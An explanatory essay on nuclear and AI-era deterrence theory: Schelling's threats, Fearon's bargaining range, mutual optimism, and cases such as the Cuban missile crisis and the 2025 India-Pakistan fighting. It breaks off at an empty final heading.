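# Deterrence between AI-capable states: predictability, belief in winning and the risk of war

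## What deterrence is and what AI adds to it

Deterrence means stopping an adversary from doing something by giving it reason to expect that the act will do it more harm than good. In international politics, the act is usually an armed attack, and states usually try to deter it by threatening an armed response. The idea is old, but most of its modern theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons and never went to war with each other. Scholars now apply the theory to AI-capable states, meaning states that can build or run the most advanced AI and use it for military or strategic ends. They disagree about whether such AI will make war between these states more or less likely.

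The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the field much of its vocabulary in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the chapter "The Art of Commitment", he wrote that to deter is to prevent someone from acting "by fear of consequences". His plainest example is a man with a gun who says "One more step and I shoot". The man needs capability, meaning a weapon that works and some skill in using it. He also needs credibility, meaning that his listener believes he would really fire. Finally, the listener must believe that he won't be shot if he stands still, because otherwise he has no reason to stop. Schelling called this the assurance, and he thought people forgot it because it usually goes unspoken.

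Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank in Washington, uses the same gunman to show two ways deterrence can fail. The listener may walk on because he doubts the gunman's nerve or aim. The think tank's historical example of this is the failure of Britain and France to deter Germany from invading Poland in 1939. Or the listener may grab for the gun because he expects to be shot whatever he does. Stronger threats help with the first problem but worsen the second. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, calls this the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more severe and more believable also weaken the promise to hold back. For example, when a state moves bombers up to a rival's border, its threat becomes more credible, but the rival has less reason to trust its promise of restraint. This is why Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, requires that the pain appear to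 depend on the victim's own behaviour.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something, such as withdraw. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it has to move first, set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough. Schelling thought that a threat to make a rival stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence and is harder to make work. A threat to attack a rival's AI project unless the rival halts it is a threat of this kind.

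A little notation shows what a deterring state can work on. Let *V* be the value of the prize to a would-be attacker, *p* the attacker's chance of getting it, *C* the cost of attacking (including whatever the victim does in return) and *S* the value of leaving things as they are. The attacker holds back when

*pV* − *C* < *S*.

Deterrence by denial lowers *p*, the attack's chance of success, through air defences, hardened buildings, concealment or spare capacity. Deterrence by punishment raises *C*, the cost of attacking, by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Assurances and rewards raise *S*, the value of the status quo to the attacker. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of success is 30%, the attack costs 20 and the status quo is worth nothing. Attacking then yields 10 on average, which is better than the status quo. If the defender cuts the chance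 of success to 10%, or doubles the cost to 40, attacking yields minus 10. If the defender instead raises the value of the status quo to 15, attacking still yields 10, but the attacker does better by keeping the peace.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, applies these three levers to protecting AI laboratories and data centres in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He warns that denial works only if an attack takes substantial resources. An invasion always does, but a cyberattack may take so few that a one-in-fifty chance of success makes it worth trying. The defender must also invest in denial in advance, whether or not an attack comes. Punishment can take fewer resources because the defender commits them in full only if the threat fails, but carrying it out may hurt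 the defender too, which gives an attacker reason to doubt the threat. Punishment also requires the defender to identify the attacker.

### First strikes and second strikes

Nuclear weapons shifted deterrence heavily towards punishment. They let a state strike an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, as the political scientist James Fearon, drawing on Schelling, explains in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. In an earlier age it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it, but its nuclear forces now make it fairly safe from invasion. Although it could not win a war against the United States, it could do enough damage that winning would not be worthwhile for the United States.

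This protection holds only if the weapons survive long enough for their owner to use them. A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they leave the ground. Both sides feared one early in the Cold War, since each kept much of its striking power in bombers on airfields that the other could find. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, describes the years from 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty when the two powers stumbled through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Both then spread their weapons out, putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which an enemy would have to find and sink all at once. By the late 1960s each had a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate.

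When both sides have such forces, they are in mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each can destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD describes what the two arsenals can do, so it can hold whether or not either government likes it. It does not rule out conflict. Fearon compares war between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the bids are risks of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the dispute may outbid a side with a better army. So a state with a large lead in conventional weapons, or in AI, would still face a rival that could respond to losing on the battlefield by raising the risk of nuclear escalation.

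Whether a crisis under these conditions turns into a war depends partly on how much each side would reduce its losses by striking first. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by doing so. Suppose a government puts its loss at 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first, because its attack would weaken the reply, and zero if there is peace. It then does better to strike as soon as it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. If the enemy's submarines would survive and reply in full, the loss from striking first is also 100, and waiting is better unless an enemy attack is certain. Fear of attack also reinforces itself because, as Schelling observed, an enemy who believes that we are about to attack has more reason to attack, and to do it sooner. Anything that makes nuclear forces easier to find, or leads a government to think they are, lowers the threshold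 for striking first.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Attacks that spring from fear are either preventive or pre-emptive. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack, but the Israeli government feared what the reactor would lead to in some years' time. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is from June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Such disputes are typical, because a pre-emptive attack removes the evidence of what the enemy would have done.

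Mueller, who writes about AI, also notes that a pre-emptive war may be lawful, while a preventive one usually is not. A secure second-strike capability removes much of the motive for pre-emption, because striking first would do little to limit the damage from retaliation. It does less to discourage preventive war. A government that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong in five years is worried about that future rather than an imminent attack, and it may doubt that the forces protecting it today will still protect it then.

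### Where AI comes in

The United States and China are the main rivals in almost all of this literature. Few countries produce frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that only the United States and perhaps China could reach the next important advances if these need far more computing power than anyone has yet used. Russia matters mainly for its nuclear arsenal. AI bears on deterrence between these states in three ways, and an argument that is sound about one can be quite wrong about another. It is a tool in ordinary military work, a possible threat to nuclear forces, and the object of a race.

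As a tool, AI sorts intelligence, identifies targets, plans logistics, and finds or fixes vulnerabilities in computer networks. It changes how well an army fights, much as radar and the telegraph did, so it mostly affects *p* in the inequality above, for attackers and defenders alike. Fearon expects that the first states to exploit it well could take or hold disputed territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital, but he doubts that it would let them conquer such a rival. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the institution absorbs it.

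The United States has already used AI in a large war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications, ranks targets, and proposes which unit should strike them and with what munitions. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That figure does not show how much Maven contributed, and a campaign against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, is a poor guide to a war with China. Human officers are supposed to review each target, though critics told the press that the pace could turn review into a formality. Klare covers only American practice, so his account is not evidence that Chinese forces lag behind. The two countries' military AI is hard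 to compare, which matters for deterrence. Kreps points out, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that AI has no counterpart to a missile count and that much of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot inspect. Several governments have given assurances that humans will make nuclear launch decisions, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them.

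The possible threat to nuclear forces is different because it bears directly on the secure second strike. Submarines deter because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues ask what would follow if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the world would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the United States would not yet have sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines on its first deployment. This is a thought experiment, and they acknowledge that no one can yet measure how far AI speeds up science. They also mention AI-assisted searches for superconductors that could make magnetic detectors more practical at sea, but this work has produced no confirmed breakthrough. Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain out of reach, since a threatened state has many ways to hide its weapons or deliver them by other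 routes. But Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch its weapons in a crisis.

In the third case, states compete to obtain AI itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, as AI systems take over the work of improving AI. They think the first state to get there might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall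 and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to follow close behind and use the technology better than the Americans do.

A race of this kind can lead to war before either side has won it. The state that is behind may decide to bomb, hack or sabotage its rival's laboratories and data centres while it still can, which would be a preventive attack as defined above. Mueller considers this the path to war most closely tied to the race. He also holds that leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more here than the actual pace. Leaders who are convinced that a rival will soon be able to dominate them may act even if the technology could never have made that possible.

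Winning the race to build AI, winning a war fought with AI, and believing that one will win either are different things that are easy to confuse. A state could lead the race and still be unable to fight a nuclear rival without unacceptable losses. It could also be certain of a victory it has no chance of getting, and deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. The literature is divided on whether AI will make the result of a conflict clearer to both sides or let each believe that it would win. Kreps hopes that advanced AI will help rivals forecast the results of their actions and arrive at roughly the same forecast. Rendall and colleagues think AI is so hard to count and measure that two governments might go to war, each believing that it had a good chance of winning. Pruet and colleagues add that a clearer view of a rival can itself be dangerous if it reveals a chance of victory.

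## Why a predictable outcome supports deterrence

If two governments agree about how a war between them would end, they have a good reason not to fight it. The side that expects to lose could give up in advance what the war would take from it, and both would avoid the destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the fact that wars still happen as the central puzzle of the subject.

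Fearon argues that the usual explanations for war don't show why the two sides failed to make a bargain that gave each at least what it expected from fighting. These explanations, which may all be true, include the absence of a world government to prevent war, an attacker's expectation that it would gain more than it lost, and a declining state's fear of a rising one. Fearon looks for an answer that holds even for leaders who weigh the likely losses and risks. He sets aside irrational leaders, as well as leaders who order wars that other people suffer for, although he thinks the latter matter a great deal in practice. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, gives a reason to consider irrationality too. Many of the newer nuclear powers have personal rulers whom institutions and public opinion do little to restrain, so these rulers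 are freer to act on overconfidence and other common biases.

### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and let *x* be the share that A holds under a settlement, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability *p*, and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. The war does damage worth *cA* to A and *cB* to B, measured in shares of the territory, so *cA* = 0.1 means that A would give up a tenth of the territory to avoid the damage. On average, A gets *p* − *cA* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *cB*.

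A prefers a settlement to war if its share *x* is larger than *p* − *cA*. B keeps 1 − *x*, and it prefers the settlement if this is more than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which is the same as saying that *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both therefore prefer any settlement for which

*p* − *cA* < *x* < *p* + *cB*.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, so it exists whenever war costs anything, however strong one side is. Suppose *p* = 0.6, *cA* = 0.1 and *cB* = 0.15. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.25. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the territory is better for both than war. If they divide it according to their chances of winning, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, and each saves what the war would have cost it.

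Fearon's argument assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value, and that the two can divide whatever they are quarrelling over. People have questioned the last assumption most, since a throne or a holy city seems hard to split. Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other or make concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war between rational states but doubts that this happens often.

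The range does not determine which settlement the two will reach. Suppose A can seize some of the territory and leave B to choose between accepting the loss and fighting. If both know all the numbers, A takes 0.75, the most B will give up without fighting. There is no war, but B keeps only 0.25, no more than it would have expected from fighting.

Fearon finds two main reasons why states fail to reach a deal within the range. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other does not, and it may get a better deal by exaggerating or hiding them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once that side becomes stronger.

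Private information can leave both sides expecting to win, but it can also cause a war when they agree about the odds. Suppose A and B both put A's chances at 0.6, but A doesn't know how much a war would harm B. The harm to B may be 0.15, as before, or only 0.05. If A demands 0.65, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.75, B will accept if the harm would be 0.15 but fight if it would be 0.05. Since a war is worth 0.5 to A, the larger demand is better for A on average if A thinks the greater harm is more than 60% likely. So A may knowingly run a risk of war of nearly 40% to gain an extra tenth of the territory.

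A learns nothing from B's announcement that it would fight, because B would gain by saying so even if it planned to give way. German leaders reasoned like this in July 1914. Gottlieb von Jagow, the secretary of state, told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, such warnings did little to change minds in Berlin.

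### Foreseen ruin and foreseen defeat

A conflict can be predictable in two ways that have different effects. Outcome predictability means both sides can foresee roughly how a war between them would end. Response predictability means each side can foresee how the other would respond to a given act. In the example just given, A and B agreed about the outcome, and the danger came entirely from A not knowing how B would respond. In the usual view of the Korean War, which Fearon mentions, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North.

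Nuclear weapons make the outcome of an all-out war unusually easy to foresee. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, whose members included Joseph Nye, compared this foresight to a crystal ball in its 1983 book *Living with Nuclear Weapons*. Most of the leaders who went to war in August 1914 expected it to be short. If a crystal ball had shown them Europe in 1918, with millions dead and the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies gone, they would probably have drawn back. Leaders since 1945 have had something like that crystal ball, because they know what one fairly small bomb did to Hiroshima and can work out what thousands of larger ones would do.

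A leader can be deterred from nuclear war without a precise forecast of the damage. The Hoover Institution describes the effects of nuclear weapons as enormous but hard to quantify, because they depend on the number and size of the weapons each side uses, where they explode and what they hit. A president cannot know whether a war would kill thirty million of his citizens or a hundred million, but he knows enough to decide against it.

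Such costs widen the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 but the war costs each side five times the value of the territory, the range runs from −4.4 to 5.6. A state's share of the territory can only run from 0 to 1, so each state would rather give up all of it than fight an all-out war. A would also accept less risk of war to get a better deal. In the earlier example, it would accept almost a 40% risk to raise its share from 0.65 to 0.75, but with the higher cost it would accept less than 2%.

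Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, called this change the nuclear revolution. Once both sides have a secure second strike, a state can no longer protect its people by winning battles. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis concluded that war between the superpowers should be very unlikely, that serious crises should be rare, and that a state should gain little politically from having more warheads than its rival. He had already stated the central idea in 1980, in a line that the deterrence critic Ward Wilson quotes: "Deterrence comes from having enough weapons to destroy the other's cities."

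No two nuclear powers have ever fought an all-out war. The crystal-ball argument would explain this, but so might luck, the memory of 1945, or the lack of a quarrel worth such a war, and we cannot tell these explanations apart from a single stretch of history. In the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin writes that more than one prominent scholar has told him the field already knows all it needs to about how nuclear deterrence works. He thinks this certainty has discouraged people from finding out how governments really made their decisions. The crystal-ball argument also assumes that leaders consider the predicted outcome of a war and believe it, an assumption that the biases McDermott describes call into question.

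A one-sided victory can be as easy to foresee as mutual ruin, but it has very different effects. Suppose A would win a war with a probability of 0.95, and fighting would bring losses equal to 0.02 of the disputed territory's value for A and 0.04 for B. The bargaining range then runs from 0.93 to 0.99, so A can demand 99% of the territory and a rational B will hand it over. B avoids war but fails to deter A. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. All three let in the Red Army almost without a shot because they could see how a war would end, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed them.

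Even this kind of peace is not guaranteed, because a weaker state that foresees defeat will make concessions only if it believes it will gain something by them. In October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, which refused although its army was far weaker. Finland's leaders partly thought that Stalin was bluffing and partly doubted that he would stop at what he was asking for. Finland fought and lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence.

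The better forecasts Kreps hopes AI will provide would therefore support deterrence if they showed that a war would ruin both sides. But a forecast that one side would win with few losses would give that state more bargaining power in every dispute, and the weaker state might have peace only as long as it gave way.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A defender that expects war to ruin it also has trouble making its threats believable. If the United States would rather lose West Berlin than fight a nuclear war over it, the Soviet Union has reason to doubt an American threat to fight one.

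Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) is "the threat that leaves something to chance". The defender takes steps that might lead to all-out war whether or not anyone chooses it, perhaps through a false alarm, an officer's panic or a misreading of the enemy's movements. It therefore does not have to claim that it will start such a war. Schelling compares this to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a man who says he will drown himself along with his companion, but if he starts to rock the boat, the companion has to take the danger seriously.

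American troops in Europe were Schelling's main example. People usually described them as a trip wire that would certainly set off general war if the Soviet army crossed it. He preferred to think of them as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of general war would grow as the Soviet army advanced. On this view, the West could deter an attack with forces that would probably lose a local war, because even a local war would put both sides in danger of a much larger one.

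The size of the risk matters, and Schelling works it out. Say that an attacker gains 1 if it ignores the threat and nothing happens, and loses *X* if war follows. With a risk *r* of war, its average result from going ahead is (1 − *r*) − *rX*. This is less than zero, and the attacker does better to stop, when

*r* > 1/(1 + *X*).

If an attacker would lose 19 times as much in a war as it hopes to gain, any risk of war above 5% is enough to deter it. A small risk is also safer for the defender, which may have misjudged the attacker. Suppose the defender gains 1 if the threat works and loses 19 in a war, and there is a one in five chance that the attacker will go ahead whatever the defender threatens. Threatening certain war then gives the defender an average loss of 3, so it would do better to make no threat. Threatening a 6% risk of war gives it an average gain of about 0.57.

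Schelling's threat deters through uncertainty about whether a war will come, so it needs less response predictability. It still depends on outcome predictability, because the risk would not frighten both sides unless they were sure that war would be a disaster. If the attacker would lose only as much from war as it hopes to gain, so that *X* is 1, the defender needs a risk of more than 50%, which is close to a decision to fight.

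It still requires some response predictability. Schelling writes that the ideal device would be a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day the wheel would have a certain chance of setting off total war, and it would keep spinning until the Russians met his demands. He wants the Russians to know the odds, and they also need assurance that the wheel will stop if they comply. Deterrence can work when the other side's response is left to chance, provided that both sides have a similar idea of the odds and can see a way to end the risk.

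In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had a way out but did not share an estimate of the odds. The crisis began after each side misjudged what the other would do. American intelligence had judged in September that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have hoped that President Kennedy would accept them once they were in place. Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. Both men had a much clearer idea of how an all-out war would end. The United States had many more long-range weapons, but an American air force general told Kennedy that even an air strike on Cuba would probably miss some of the missiles there.

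On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another strayed into Soviet airspace in the far north. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both see that they were losing control of events, and they settled the next day. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In Fearon's terms, their settlement fell within a very wide bargaining range. They wanted a settlement because they foresaw ruin, and they wanted it quickly because they feared losing control, which fits Schelling's argument.

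But the crisis also suggests that leaders will accept a high risk of war. Kennedy kept up the blockade even though, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he put the chance that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war at between one in three and even. *The Nuclear Seduction* draws on admissions by other leaders, in Washington, Moscow and elsewhere, that they also knew on numerous occasions during the Cold War that their actions could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the danger arose in Third World conflicts, where neither superpower's survival was at stake. This record fits badly with Jervis's expectation that serious crises would be rare, although in 1962 the Soviet Union did not yet have the secure second strike that his argument requires.

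### Safety at the top and fighting below

If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox and usually trace it to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. It follows from Schelling's arithmetic. A state that would lose 19 times as much in an all-out war as it could gain from a limited attack holds back if it thinks the attack carries a 6% risk of such a war. It attacks if it comes to believe that both governments can control escalation and that the risk is only 1%.

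Schelling's threat and the paradox thus depend on opposite beliefs about control. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify nuclear crises by how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. When the incentive is weak, they expect brinkmanship of the kind Schelling described if control is poor, and the paradox if control is good. McClafferty (2026) applies this scheme to South Asia in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* and adds that leaders act on their beliefs about control, which may be wrong.

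India and Pakistan tested such beliefs in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. Two were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, which observers had widely thought too sensitive for India to hit. Those strikes spared Pakistani military targets, and India maintains that it used a military hotline to explain that its operation was limited. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, and both sides then used drones and missiles. By 10 May India was firing missiles at 11 Pakistani airbases, and Pakistan was attacking Indian bases in return. The two sides agreed a ceasefire that day, after heavy American diplomacy.

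Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) counts this as only the third case of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear states, after the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union and the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Any general lesson therefore rests on very few cases, but much of what happened fits the paradox. Clary finds that both governments tried to calibrate their attacks and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. Probably fewer than 200 people died in total. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries, concludes that both sides took greater conventional risks because they thought they could control escalation.

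India and Pakistan were more confident than their ability to predict each other justified. Clary reports that each side was sometimes surprised by the other's choices, and probably saw some replies as escalation when the other side considered them proportionate. The most dangerous example was India's strike on Nur Khan, an airbase near the Pakistani capital. The base is just over a mile from the military body that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended. The American government also changed its mind about the risk. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the fighting "none of our business", but on 9 May, after alarming intelligence, he telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to urge talks.

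McClafferty's interviews are weaker evidence about the leaders. Her interviewees were looking back on the crisis, and most had probably played no part in the decisions. Indian and Pakistani interviewees also disagreed about how weak the incentives to use nuclear weapons first had been.

The paradox is a real drawback of stable deterrence, but it does not show that a foreseeable nuclear outcome fails to deter. In 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a full-scale war that killed thousands of soldiers and split Pakistan in two. When they fought in 2025, both had nuclear weapons, and neither army tried to conquer territory. Other things had also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if foreseeing ruin deterred the two countries from full-scale war but not from limited fighting.

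India wants to show that it has room for conventional strikes below the nuclear threshold. Pakistan tries to remove that room by Schelling's method. Its declared policy is meant to persuade India that a large conventional attack could lead to nuclear use, so that no level of serious fighting looks safe. The United States shows a confidence similar to India's. Perry World House (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying in August that the United States would focus on limited options with a chance of "favorably managing escalation". Such a plan depends heavily on predicting how an enemy would respond during a war.

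India and Pakistan both came out of the crisis believing their approach had worked. Modi described India's military response as the "new normal" and promised to strike again after any future terrorist attack. Pakistan's foreign ministry said its counterstrikes had made its deterrence more credible and dispelled any illusion of Indian conventional superiority. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch one of the most alarming parts of the crisis, because it encourages both sides to accept more risk next time. She expects that India may take bolder steps, and that Pakistan may feel it must respond faster and harder.

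## How belief in winning can lead to war

India and Pakistan drew opposite conclusions from the same four days of fighting. Rivals who disagree in this way before a war may find it hard to avoid one. The central argument of *The Causes of War* (1973), by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, is that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative power, and end when the fighting has brought them to agree. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, quote him as blaming "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" and rank this among the most widely accepted explanations of war.

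### When no deal satisfies both sides

A state won't accept less in negotiations than it expects to get by fighting. If two states both expect to get a lot, they may ask for more than there is to divide. The bargaining range described above always exists because it assumes that both sides put A's chance of winning at the same *p*. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance at *pA* and B puts its own chance at *pB*. A will insist on at least *pA* − *cA* of the territory, and B on at least *pB* − *cB*. No deal satisfies both when these demands add up to more than 1, which is the same as saying that

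*pA* + *pB* > 1 + *cA* + *cB*.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war over a territory at 0.7, and B puts its own at 0.6. Only one of them can win, so these estimates can't both be right. Scholars call this mutual optimism. If each expects the war to cost it the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory, A will insist on at least 0.6 of it and B on at least 0.5. Together they demand more than the whole territory, so no deal is possible. If each expects a cost of 0.4, A will settle for 0.3 and B for 0.2, which leaves half the territory to bargain over. The higher expected costs give them reason to negotiate, even though both are as sure of winning as before.

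Believing that a war would bring small losses therefore matters as much as believing it can be won. A government raises its demand by the same amount whether it lowers its estimate of its losses by 0.1 or raises its estimate of its chance of winning by 0.1. But expecting small losses does not by itself rule out a deal. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, point out that rivals who are uncertain only about the losses from war always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

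Two sides can fail to find a deal even when one of them thinks it will probably lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.9, B puts its own at 0.35 and each expects war losses worth 0.1 of what is in dispute, A will demand at least 0.8 of it and B at least 0.25. These demands add up to 1.05, so no deal can satisfy both.

The condition also implies that if the two sides' expected costs together at least equal the value of the prize, a deal exists even when both are certain of victory. This is because their estimated chances of winning cannot add up to more than 2. Nuclear powers expect the costs of an all-out war to be many times the value of the prize. Optimism could leave them without a deal only if both governments believed they could avoid most of these costs, perhaps because the war would stay limited or because they could destroy the enemy's weapons first.

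### What a rival's readiness to fight reveals

A weak point in Blainey's thesis is that if A is confident because it knows something good about its own army, B's willingness to fight should make A suspect that B knows something good about its own army too. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that mutual optimism will never cause war between rational rivals who think this through.

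A dice game illustrates this. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins a point from the other. Against a random roll, Alice should play with a 4, 5 or 6, since she is more likely to win than lose. But Bob reasons in the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob works this out too, which makes a 5 too low and leaves only the 6s. Two 6s tie, and both players still pay the fee, so neither should play, whatever they roll.

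The general proof averages over all the situations in which the two states would go to war. In each one, A expects, given what it knows, to do at least as well from war as from a settlement, so the same must be true on average across all of them. This holds for B too. But across these situations the two states' average chances of winning add up to 1, as do their average shares of a settlement, and war also causes losses, so they cannot both do at least as well on average by fighting as by settling.

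This result assumes that war happens only if both sides stand firm, so either can choose a settlement instead. It also assumes that both know when war is about to begin, and that they agreed on the odds before either received private information. Leaders do not have to be perfectly rational. Fey and Ramsay show that the result holds even if leaders ignore unwelcome news or fail to draw a conclusion from the absence of a warning. It can fail if leaders rule out something that is true.

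Deterrence can also fail if the two sides start with different estimates of their odds of winning, for reasons unrelated to secrets. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam, 2006) discusses a model in which two nations disagree from the outset about which would win a fight to the finish. Such disagreements seem most likely over weapons that nobody has used against an equal opponent. The United States and China have never fought each other with advanced AI, so their planners have no shared experience that would bring their estimates closer.

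### Whether a state can choose peace by itself

Slantchev and Tarar criticize Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can impose a settlement instead of fighting. They argue that a state that wants peace has to offer its rival something the rival prefers to war. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a quarter of the prize's value in the war, so fighting is worth 0.25 of the prize to each. If the settlement gives A 0.8 and B only 0.2, B would rather fight. Yet there is no war in Fey and Ramsay's model, because A can choose the settlement and B has to accept it. This result holds even when neither side has private information, so learning cannot be what prevents the war.

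Fey and Ramsay compared their setting to a crisis in which leaders have a hotline. Once both leaders know that war is coming, at least one will want to call the other with an offer that the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar show that if the state that is satisfied with the status quo could always prolong the talks in this way, it would never concede anything, because its rival could not fight without its consent.

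Fey and Ramsay's result is closely related to a finding in economics that two rational traders can't both knowingly expect to gain from the same bet. Slantchev and Tarar think the comparison with war is misleading, because a state can't turn down an invasion the way a trader can turn down a bet. Traders also learn more from each other, since someone who offers to shake on a bet must think he will win it. A state that prepares to fight may be strong, or it may be weak and bluffing to win concessions, so its rival can't tell how much to revise its own estimate. The same incentive to bluff made it easy for Berlin to dismiss Russia's warnings in July 1914.

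Slantchev and Tarar describe two ways in which optimism can still lead rational states to war. One is the gamble over an offer from the previous section, except that A is now uncertain about B's strength instead of its costs. Suppose B demands more territory and would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. War would cost each side 0.1. A strong B will then accept 0.6 of the territory, and a weak one 0.3. If A offers 0.6, it gets peace for certain and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, and that war is worth only 0.2 to A. The low offer is better for A on average if it thinks B is less than 60% likely to be strong. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic in that case and B optimistic if it is strong, so war happens if and only if both are optimistic.

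When B refuses the low offer, A realises that B is strong and would now like to offer more. Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism therefore did not cause the war, because A had lost its optimism before the fighting began. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A may keep some of its optimism. If B could be weak, strong or somewhere in between, A learns only that B isn't weak when B refuses the lowest offer. A may then make a middling offer, which a strong B would also refuse.

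Belief in winning can also lead to war through costly signalling. A state that thinks its rival is overconfident may try to correct this by mobilising troops or making threats that would be hard to take back. The rival will be convinced only by steps that a weak state would be afraid to take, and those steps carry a real risk of war. Two states can therefore end up at war without intending to, while each is trying to reduce the other's confidence.

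### War without mutual optimism

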